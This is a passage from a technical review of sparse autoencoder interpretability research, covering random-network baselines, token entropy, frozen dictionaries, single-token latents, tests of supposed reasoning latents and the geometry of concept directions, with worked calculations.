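$H_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0 nats in a trained model, zeroing the activation adds 8 nats, and the reconstruction recovers 7.6 of them, or 95%.

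An untrained model predicts no better than guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or 10.82 nats, and the random model's loss is close to this whether its activations are kept or replaced with zeros. If the original loss is 10.86 and the loss with zeros is 10.82, the denominator (the loss with zeros minus the original loss) is −0.04. A reconstruction with a loss of 10.84 then "recovers" 50%, and one with a loss of 10.80 recovers −50%. These percentages are noise, and the model had no useful prediction to recover. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the measure as meaningful only for trained models.

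Loss recovered is the measure most closely tied to learned computation, but it cannot be used to compare trained networks with random ones. A high value in a trained model shows that the reconstruction keeps what the model needs for its predictions, but not that the model uses the individual latents as units, because the measure depends only on their sum.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected trained and random networks to have different kinds of latents in spite of the similar scores. To check, they took the passages in which a latent was most active and added up its activity on each vocabulary item. If a share $p_v$ of the total falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

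$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads its activity evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so later layers had fewer latents tied to a single token. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

Plotting entropy against the fuzzing score for each latent separates the networks much better than either measure alone. In the random networks, latents with high entropy, meaning they fired on many different tokens, tended to have explanations with low scores. The trained network had some of these too, but only it had high-entropy latents whose explanations scored well, which Heap and colleagues take as evidence of complex semantic features. The control had neither low entropies nor good scores.

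A random sample of latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model gives an idea of the difference. In the three randomised versions, the top examples of all nine sampled latents were dominated by a single token:

| Network | Tokens on which the sampled latents fired |
|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | "trainers", "papers", "Fest" |
| Redraw, trained embeddings kept | "lat", "small", "tasks" |
| Redraw of all weights | "Pul", "Stark", "Christian" |

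This is hard to see from the written explanations. Llama's explanation for the "small" latent was adjectives of size or the things they describe, and its explanation for the "Stark" latent was nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the explanations could easily think that an untrained network had a concept of size. Of the three latents sampled from the trained network, one fired mainly on "Security", one on "Development" and "Authority" in economic contexts, and the third on an odd assortment that included pieces of computer code.

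Heap and colleagues acknowledge that token entropy is a rough measure. It treats "Dog", "dog" and "dogs" as three unrelated tokens, so a latent that fires equally on all of them has an entropy of 1.6 bits without being very abstract. Bricken and colleagues also found that single-token latents in the trained network were less specific to their token when weakly active. Token entropy would miss this because it uses only the passages with the strongest activity.

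### Why the gap narrows in larger models

Fuzzing scores rose with the size of the language model for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues speculate that this comes from the size of the autoencoder, which grew with the model. In a larger autoencoder, each latent can respond to a narrower set of inputs, which makes it easier to describe. In a random network, this could mean one latent per token. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 32,768 latents are too few for that, but 262,144 are more than enough.

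However, some of their other results count against this explanation. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained autoencoders with only about 4,000 latents, twice the number of dimensions, and only four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the large autoencoders, for both trained and random networks.

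The width of the activations may matter more. Random vectors typically have cosines of about ±0.044 in 512 dimensions and ±0.016 in 4,096, so different tokens interfere less with each other in a wide random network, and a latent for one token can fire more cleanly. There is also less room for a gap when both scores are already high. The experiments do not separate these possibilities, which all concern how easily a latent can be described and do not imply that larger models learn less.

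### Do the results conflict?

Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and some readers took it as a case against sparse autoencoders in general. Heap and colleagues changed the title to put the blame on the metrics before presenting the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones, and their experiments cover only one family of models and one collection of text.

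Replies to the first version made a similar point. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation method and offered to bet that latents from random networks are qualitatively much worse. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, and that the random networks' sampled latents were all of that kind. The same commenter claimed that no random network would have a latent that tracks position. That example is less convincing because random transformers do carry information about position, so a latent for one position, or for the start of a text, could well appear without training.

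Seen this way, the experiments of Bricken and colleagues and of Heap and colleagues mostly agree. In both, the random network had plenty of single-token latents, these scored well, and the trained network had something more that an average over all latents did not show. The differences in method are large enough that their scores should not match anyway:

| | Bricken and colleagues | Heap and colleagues |
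|---|---|---|
| Language model | One layer | Several models, up to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Activations | Hidden units of the MLP | Residual stream |
| Random weights | Trained weights, shuffled | Step-0 weights or matched redraws |
| Latents per dimension | 8 in the main run | 64 |
| Score | Correlation with predicted activity | Telling correct from incorrect marks |

The random networks of Heap and colleagues probably score well partly because the activations come from the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward directly. The scoring method also affects the results. Bricken and colleagues drew test passages from the whole range of a latent's activity, to catch latents that look consistent only when strongly active. A latent that fires only on "file" passes this test easily, while a subtle latent with a fuzzy boundary may not.

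### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the comparison around. They kept the language model as it was, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. The experimenters compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

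- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so the autoencoder can learn only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active.

They scored the results on four tasks: reconstruction, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing checks how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Causal editing swaps selected latents between two inputs. If the experimenter transfers latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

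The best restricted version scored close to full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the best version varies by task, as the results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 show.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
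| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches full training in every column. Across all the models, layers and versions tested, with three seeds each, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists.

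Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing. The causal editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.50. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained autoencoders. This is stronger evidence that the test can't distinguish the dictionaries at that layer than that the dictionaries are equally good.

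### How random the random dictionaries are

The soft-frozen decoder performs best overall, and much of the argument depends on it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that an arbitrary feature direction lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the autoencoder must perform well without meaningful directions.

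The calculation sets a very high bar, because it counts a direction as reachable only if a latent can start within a cosine of 0.8 of it. Write a latent's direction as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is its random starting point and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Both have length 1, so $w$ does too, and it meets the constraint exactly. A given feature direction $f$ is almost perpendicular to $r$ in so many dimensions, so the autoencoder can choose $u$ close to $f$, and $w$ then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about ±0.02. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal about the features while staying near its starting point.

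Tightening the constraint to 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31. Under this constraint, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the causal editing score to 0.68, while sparse probing hardly changed. Ordinary training also moves the decoder slowly. After 5% of the training steps, one autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. The experimenters suggest that autoencoders may work by making small adjustments to a random dictionary. A soft-frozen dictionary therefore resembles an ordinary one early in training, which makes it a doubtful baseline for an autoencoder that has learned nothing.

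With a fully frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random, but the encoder is still trained. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A good score on these tests is therefore evidence that the decoder directions matter little for them, not that the latents fire at random. Freezing the encoder comes closest to randomising what the two tests measure. The frozen encoder did worse than full training on sparse probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the average score with full training was 0.90.

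Even that 30% means that a few readable latents chosen from a dictionary of tens of thousands prove little, since a random encoder would also supply some. Korznikov and colleagues show examples with descriptions such as words for kindness and positive traits. Their tests on artificial data, with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, also suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well with a mostly wrong dictionary. When some features were much more common than others, three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK design recovered 43%.

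Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. Their design can show whether learning the dictionary improves a score, but not what training contributed to the language model, because every activation in the main experiments comes from a trained one. The words for kindness may have been easy to find with a random encoder because the language model's training had already grouped them together. Heap and colleagues used random networks, which test what training contributed to the language model but not whether the autoencoder divides the activations correctly. Freezing the encoder on a random network as well would show how the two effects combine.

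### Latents that reappear

Another way to test a dictionary is to retrain it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data and different random seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

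Compared with the unstable latents, 4.5 times as many stable latents had a perfect auto-interpretability score. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the experimenters removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often.

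The directions of the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents (59% to 65% of the total, against about 80%), and these dimensions were largely the same in every run, so the unstable latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that each autoencoder divides the same region differently.

All 96 autoencoders used activations from the same trained GPT-2, so a latent that reappears across them does not depend on the autoencoder's seed, but it could still depend little on the language model's training. A token's direction in a random network does not depend on the autoencoder's seed either, so autoencoders with enough latents might find the same single-token latents in that network whatever their seeds.

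## How far sparse autoencoder latents follow tokens and n-grams

Sparse autoencoders find many single-token latents in random networks and some in trained ones. If a latent in a trained network fires on every occurrence of "file", a sparse autoencoder could probably find a similar one in a random network. The share of single-token latents in a trained network's dictionary therefore affects how far the dictionary can be read as a list of what the model has learned.

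### Why reconstruction favours common n-grams

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute such latents to the imbalance between common and rare token sequences in the autoencoder's training text. Suppose one token makes up 5% of the text, a subtle pattern occurs once in a million tokens, and the autoencoder starts with the same error on both. Reducing the error on the common token by 1% then lowers the average error 500 times as much as reconstructing the subtle pattern perfectly.

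The start of each training text adds to the imbalance. The first position always holds the same marker, so the activation at the second position depends on only one ordinary token. GPT-2 can produce at most 50,257 different activations there, and the common ones recur many times in the autoencoder's training data.

This matters in later layers only if activations there still depend mostly on the last few tokens. To check, Dooms and Wilhelm cut texts down to their last few tokens and ran them through GPT-2 again. With three tokens, the activations at every layer were generally close to those from the full text.

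They then examined a popular public set of autoencoders for GPT-2. More common tokens had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents, as one would expect if the autoencoders had memorised them. The effect was weaker for pairs of tokens. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents reconstruct common unigrams and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams.

Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled 21 latents from layer 8 by hand. Nine followed a single token, such as "Pier" or "told". Four followed sets of related tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", or "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Dooms and Wilhelm count both kinds as uninteresting, but the second is better evidence of learning. In a random embedding table, "solved" is no closer to "resolved" than to "Pier", so a latent that groups "solved" with "resolved" probably depends on training, even though it ignores the context.

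### Adding a lookup table

Their remedy, the tokenized SAE, reconstructs the activation $a_t$ at a token $t$ as

$$\hat a_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a_t) + b + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

where $f(a_t)$ holds the strengths of the latents, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are their directions, $b$ is a constant vector and $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ is a vector that depends only on the token. Each entry in the table starts as half of the activation that the token produces with no context, and training then adjusts it. The latents still read the full activation, so nothing stops them from tracking tokens. They just gain less by doing so.

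At layer 8 of GPT-2, tokenized autoencoders reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents (for example, 30 instead of 40). They also reached the ordinary autoencoders' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. The comparison slightly favors the tokenized autoencoders, because the number of active latents doesn't include the table, which holds about 39 million numbers, twice as many as the encoder and decoder together.

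With the table, fewer than 5% of latents responded strongly to isolated tokens. This is partly because, even after training, the table supplies roughly half of the activation that an isolated token produces, which leaves the latents less to reconstruct on those inputs. The same latents might still follow words in ordinary text.

The researchers also tried the method on Pythia-1.4B. The figures measure how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

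| Layer | Ordinary autoencoder | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table removes 41% of the added loss at layer 12 but only 22% at layer 20, which suggests that a token's context-free vector is less useful deeper in the network. But these autoencoders trained on only 70 million tokens, which the paper describes as too few. A method that learns much faster will look good in a short run even if it doesn't end up better, though Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary autoencoders catching up.

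To find out whether the latents became more interesting, they rated 20 latents from each of five autoencoders without knowing which autoencoder each came from. They scored consistency from 1 (no clear pattern) to 5 (no exceptions) and complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

| Autoencoder | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 autoencoder | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
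| Standard with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Top-k | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The table raises complexity a lot compared with Dooms and Wilhelm's own ordinary autoencoders, but not much compared with the public one. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two averages of 20 ratings has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between 3.0 and 2.5 could easily be chance. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary.

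Removing the effects of single tokens also leaves those of longer n-grams in place. Of the first 25 latents in one tokenized autoencoder, only one tracked an overall theme, film plots. Most of the others responded to pairs of tokens, pieces of words, or words near certain punctuation. A bigram table might remove some of these too, and Dooms and Wilhelm suggest n-gram tables as future work.

### Counting single-token latents in newer models

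GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from 2023, so the figure of 35% to 45% may not hold for current models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million latents from six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They looked at the 20 strongest activations of each latent and required it to pass three tests:

- One token, including its variants, fills at least 60% of the 20 places.
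- The strongest activation exceeds the second strongest by at least 30% of its own value.
- The token is a complete word.

In GPT-2, only 364 latents passed, and 91% of them were in the first layer. The total equals 1.48% of the number of latents in one layer, compared with 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B.

The second test excludes many latents that clearly follow one token, so these low figures do not refute the estimate of 35% to 45%. For example, a latent fails if its 20 strongest activations are all on "dog" and all have the value 10, because the strongest does not exceed the second strongest. Looser thresholds that also allow pieces of words raise the GPT-2 count to 7,171, which is 29% of the latents in one layer but about 2.4% of those in all 12 layers. Dooms and Wilhelm instead counted latents that reconstruct common tokens, and these latents may also respond to other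 things in context. The share of token-following latents in large models is still quite uncertain.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether such latents affect the model's predictions. They picked latents whose directions lie close to one token's embedding, removed each latent's contribution wherever it was active, and measured the change in the model's score for that token as the next word. In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer with one set of autoencoders, the score fell significantly more than it did when they removed control latents of similar strength. Removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding could lower that token's score almost automatically, so they repeated nine of the tests with controls that were equally close to an embedding, and eight of the nine were still significant.

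Latents that follow single words are therefore not just by-products of fitting an autoencoder. The test is narrow, though, because a model can do much more with "dog" than raise its chance of being the next word. The results also depend on the autoencoder. With one family of autoencoders, the token returned to within twice its original rank about 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other latents compensated.

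### Word identity in later layers

An autoencoder might have many token latents because common tokens dominate its training, or because the activations are organised by token. Evidence from several models partly supports the second explanation.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests each layer with sets of three sentences. In an invented example, "a red car beside a white house" means the same as "next to a white house stands a red car", while "a white car beside a red house" has the same words as the first but a different meaning. A layer passes if its activations for the two equivalent sentences are closer to each other than either is to those for the third.

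The experimenters tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Failures became less common in later layers but never disappeared. The two specialised models were nearly perfect when the third sentence named a different person or place, but they struggled when only a colour or a relation between objects changed. An untrained network would presumably fail these tests too, because its averaged activations are close to a bag of words. Training evidently reduces this dependence on wording but doesn't remove it.

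The accuracy of linear probes for the input token fell to a low point in the middle layers, partly recovered, then fell again near the output. Dooms and Wilhelm found that activations stay near those of isolated tokens even in the last layer. In more than 20% of cases, the isolated token with the closest activation was the text's own last token or a near-identical one. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

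Houghton and colleagues also found a large word effect at the deepest layers. Excluding what depended on the specific context, the word itself accounted for 66% to 85% of the remaining structure for nouns and verbs. But context accounted for most of the variance overall. An autoencoder with many token latents therefore captures a real word effect in the activations but probably overstates its importance.

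Wording can also affect a model's output. In the lexicality experiments, editing a model's weights to change one fact also changed the most likely next word for 57% of unrelated questions worded like the edited one, and for 49% of those worded differently. This 8-point gap is modest compared with the damage editing did in both cases.

### Latents selected for reasoning

Token latents are easier to recognise when the label names the token, such as "told", than when it names a concept, such as "reasoning". Researchers commonly assign the "reasoning" label by collecting texts with and without written-out reasoning and picking the latents whose activity differs most. Written-out reasoning also contains more instances of words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore", so this method may pick latents that follow those words.

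Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents selected in this way. Their reasoning texts were solutions to hard mathematics problems and answers to general questions, and their other texts came from a large general collection. They cut the texts into passages of 64 tokens, took each latent's highest activation in each passage, and compared the two kinds of passage with Cohen's $d$:

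$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the averages and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the highest $d$. In the main experiments, the average $d$ of these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separate the two kinds of text fairly well.

The experimenters then found the tokens that activate each latent most and inserted a few of them into passages that contained no reasoning. They usually inserted three single tokens, but they also tried pairs, triples, and tokens with their usual preceding words. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by its largest $d$ across all insertion methods. The last column of the table converts $d$ to the probability that a random altered passage activates the latent more than a random unaltered one,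 assuming normally distributed activations.

| Class | Cohen's $d$ | Significance | Chance of higher activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | $p < 0.01$ | 71% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | $p < 0.01$ | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | $p < 0.05$ | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | | Below 56% |

The study covers 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning texts or selection method. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. In the other eight, the share ranged from 43% to 96%.

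These percentages include latents that inserted words affect only slightly. The top class alone makes up 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in two older Gemma-2 models. Choosing the best of several insertion methods probably did not inflate the figures much. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so chance alone would seldom produce a $d$ of 0.2, even in eight attempts.

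For one model and layer, the paper also gives the activations themselves, over all 100 candidates.

| Passages | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 417 | 26 |
| Without reasoning, tokens inserted | 550 | 69 |
| With reasoning | 558 | 144 |

Inserting a few tokens closes 94% of the gap between the means but only 36% of the gap between the medians. The means depend heavily on a few very large values, so the inserted tokens probably account for the strongest activations but much less of the typical ones.

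Using the highest activation in each passage may also have favoured latents that follow words. A latent that is moderately active throughout a stretch of reasoning could easily rank below one that spikes on "wait" and miss the top 100.

### Counterexamples for the remaining latents

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to hypothesize what a context-dependent latent responds to and then write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning, meant to activate the latent. It counted if the activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning text, meant to leave the latent inactive. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each.

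In the main configurations, none of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. One responded to phrases about handling things "separately" or "individually". It fired on instructions for wrapping china plates, but not on a paraphrase of a method for multiplying large numbers.

This is good evidence against taking labels at face value, but the standard is extremely strict. A few counterexamples show that a latent has exceptions, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Some of the supposedly non-reasoning texts are also debatable. For example, a step-by-step plan for packing china involves a kind of reasoning, and a latent for planning ought to respond to it.

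Ma and colleagues also increased the activity of three latents while the model answered test questions. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but increasing one of the latents lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This drop does not show that the latent encodes reasoning, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction can harm a model's performance.

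### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about a simplified activation:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue word such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. The autoencoder's dictionary contains all $k$ directions, which are orthogonal, and its loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total activation.

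The best code shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller ones to zero. The cue keeps a coefficient of $a - \lambda/2$ if $a$ is large enough. The coefficients of $g$ are typically only about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so with many directions most of them fall below the threshold. If $z_2, \dots, z_k$ are the coefficients that remain, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

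With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.9. The code keeps at most 48% of the reasoning part's expected squared length if that part has 100 directions, and at most 0.3% if it has 900.

In the theorem's model, a sparse code keeps what is the same every time and drops what varies in many small ways. The model assumes that reasoning varies like this, so the theorem doesn't show it. If reasoning also had a stable direction of its own, then by the same calculation the code would keep that direction along with the cue. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests, which seems appropriate.

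### Can a cue-word latent take part in reasoning?

A latent that responds to "wait" could still be part of how a model reasons. If the model writes "wait" before checking a step, a latent that makes "wait" more likely may well lead to more checking.

Ma and colleagues accept most of this, and they do not treat words and reasoning as opposites. They answer that steering such a latent can make the model write "wait" more often, after which the model's existing tendencies produce the more reflective text. The latent may contain no information about what the model is reconsidering or why. They also allow that some latents may combine a cue with aspects of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many latents. Their conclusion is about whether a single latent can be read as a representation of reasoning.

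That answer addresses what a latent represents, but not whether the model needs it. Cho and colleagues showed that removing word latents can change a model's output, so a latent that follows a word may still matter. A more direct test would remove the "wait" latent while a model is solving problems and check whether the model still corrects its mistakes using other words.

The autoencoder could also explain the failure to find reasoning latents. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) argue in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that encoding tokens one at a time favours details that change from token to token. They instead average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train the autoencoder on the average. If the token-specific parts are independent, averaging over $n$ tokens divides their variance by $n$, while anything constant throughout the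 turn is unchanged.

In one of Der and colleagues' examples, a reply wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The averaged autoencoder had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary one had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the error. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

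In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, with a billion tokens of training text and 65,536 latents per autoencoder. They sampled 1,000 latents from each autoencoder and, for each latent, ten contexts that activated it strongly. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of its ten contexts shared a concept that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In an ordinary autoencoder, 17.2% of the sampled latents passed, compared with 34.8% in one trained on averages over 32 to 512 tokens. A latent with no clear pattern also fails this test, so the other 82.8% of the ordinary latents do not all follow tokens.

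They also looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. On passages rewritten to remove cue words such as "wait", the latents chosen from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5% of cases, while the one from the averaged autoencoder detected 66%. The activations therefore contain signs of backtracking that do not depend on those cue words.

The signs could still be fairly shallow. Averaging activations over a passage roughly records its vocabulary, even in an untrained network, and a text about a blocked road and a second attempt has a recognisable vocabulary even without "wait". Wang and colleagues compared autoencoders on a single trained model, so their results show that averaging helps to find these latents, but not how much the latents depend on the model's training.

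## Do embedding geometry, position curves and clusters come from training?

Researchers also draw conclusions from how directions and activations are arranged, such as the angles between concepts, the curve that activations follow along a text, or the groups in a scatter plot. These arrangements are easy to overinterpret, because some are almost unavoidable in a space with thousands of dimensions and others come from the way PCA works.

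### Angles in thousands of dimensions

Take two vectors $x$ and $y$ of length 1 that point in independent random directions in $d$ dimensions. Their cosine is $x \cdot y$, which averages zero. Each $x_i^2$ and each $y_i^2$ averages $1/d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot y)^2] = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}[x_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[y_i^2] = d \cdot \frac{1}{d^2} = \frac{1}{d}$$

and a typical cosine is about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 4096$ this is 1/64, or 0.016, and 95% of random pairs are between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees apart. Near-orthogonality between two concept directions is therefore not a finding at this size, since almost any two directions have it. A cosine of 0.1 would be very unusual for a pair chosen in advance. Someone who searches for similar pairs needs a stricter standard, because 1,000 random directions form about 500,000 pairs, and the largest cosine among them is typically around 0.075.

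This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations usually vary much more in some directions than others. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, the expected squared cosine between two centred activations is roughly $\sum_i \lambda_i^2 / (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2$. When almost all the variance is spread evenly over 40 of the 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine has a magnitude of about 0.16 instead of 0.016. The uniform baseline would then place a typical cosine about ten standard deviations from zero.

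A network doesn't need orthogonal directions to keep features separate. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction that a feature adds to the activation from the direction that a linear probe uses to read it. Suppose that "cat" adds $(1, 0)$ and "happy" adds $(0.8, 0.6)$. The probes $(1, -4/3)$ and $(0, 5/3)$ read "cat" and "happy" respectively, with no interference from the other feature. The cosine is 0.8 between the two added directions and −0.8 between the two probes. A claim about the angle between two concepts should therefore specify which kind of direction it refers to.

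### A disputed geometry of animals and mammals

A well-known claim about angles comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token and turns the final activation into scores for the next token. They first whiten the rows, which means centring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction without correlations. Then they estimate a vector $\ell$ for each category, such as animals. Making a text more likely to mention an animal should not change the relative chances of mammals and birds, and from this they derive that

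$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For the nouns, the cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

Golechha and colleagues got similar pictures from emotion words, from meaningless categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and from an untrained unembedding matrix. Whitening partly explains this. If $G$ is a whitened matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, then $G^\top G = nI$, and the squared inner products between all pairs of rows add up to $n^2 d$. Their average is therefore $d$, which is also the average squared length of a row. If the rows have similar lengths, a typical cosine between two tokens must be about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any such matrix, trained or not.

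Nested word lists also produce orthogonality. Suppose all token vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. If a parent category has $p$ words, including all the words of a child category, then $\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{child}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}}$ both equal $1/p$. The parent vector is then exactly orthogonal to the difference $\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}$, even if the words are unrelated, such as "toaster" and "penguin" in the child category, with "jelly" and "cactus" added in the parent. Golechha and colleagues make the same point with invented categories of letters.

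In a reply to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. One replaces the parent with a random category, which moves the cosine far from zero. Park takes this as evidence that high dimensionality does not explain the result. But if $a$ and $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between $a - p$ and $p$ is about −0.71 because the difference contains $-p$. This baseline therefore shows that the mammal vector contains the animal vector, which nested word lists alone can produce.

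The second baseline assigns the trained vectors to words at random. With complete word lists, orthogonality survived the shuffling. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the lists were no longer nested. The real cosines stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. The simple model above gives a similar value. The parent's sample now contains only 70% of the child's words, and if both samples shrink in proportion, the cosine becomes

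$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{p/c - 0.4}}$$

where $c$ is the number of words in the child category. This is −0.24 if the parent is twice as large as the child.

The real vectors escape this effect presumably because animal words have a direction in common, so that one sample of them has nearly the same average as another. A random matrix has no such common direction, and the result is good evidence that training created one. It is weaker evidence for the orthogonality itself. If category vectors were plain averages and the children together made up the whole parent, the inner products in question would average zero over the children, weighted by size, whatever the vectors were. (The actual estimates are more complicated than averages, and individual children could still deviate.)

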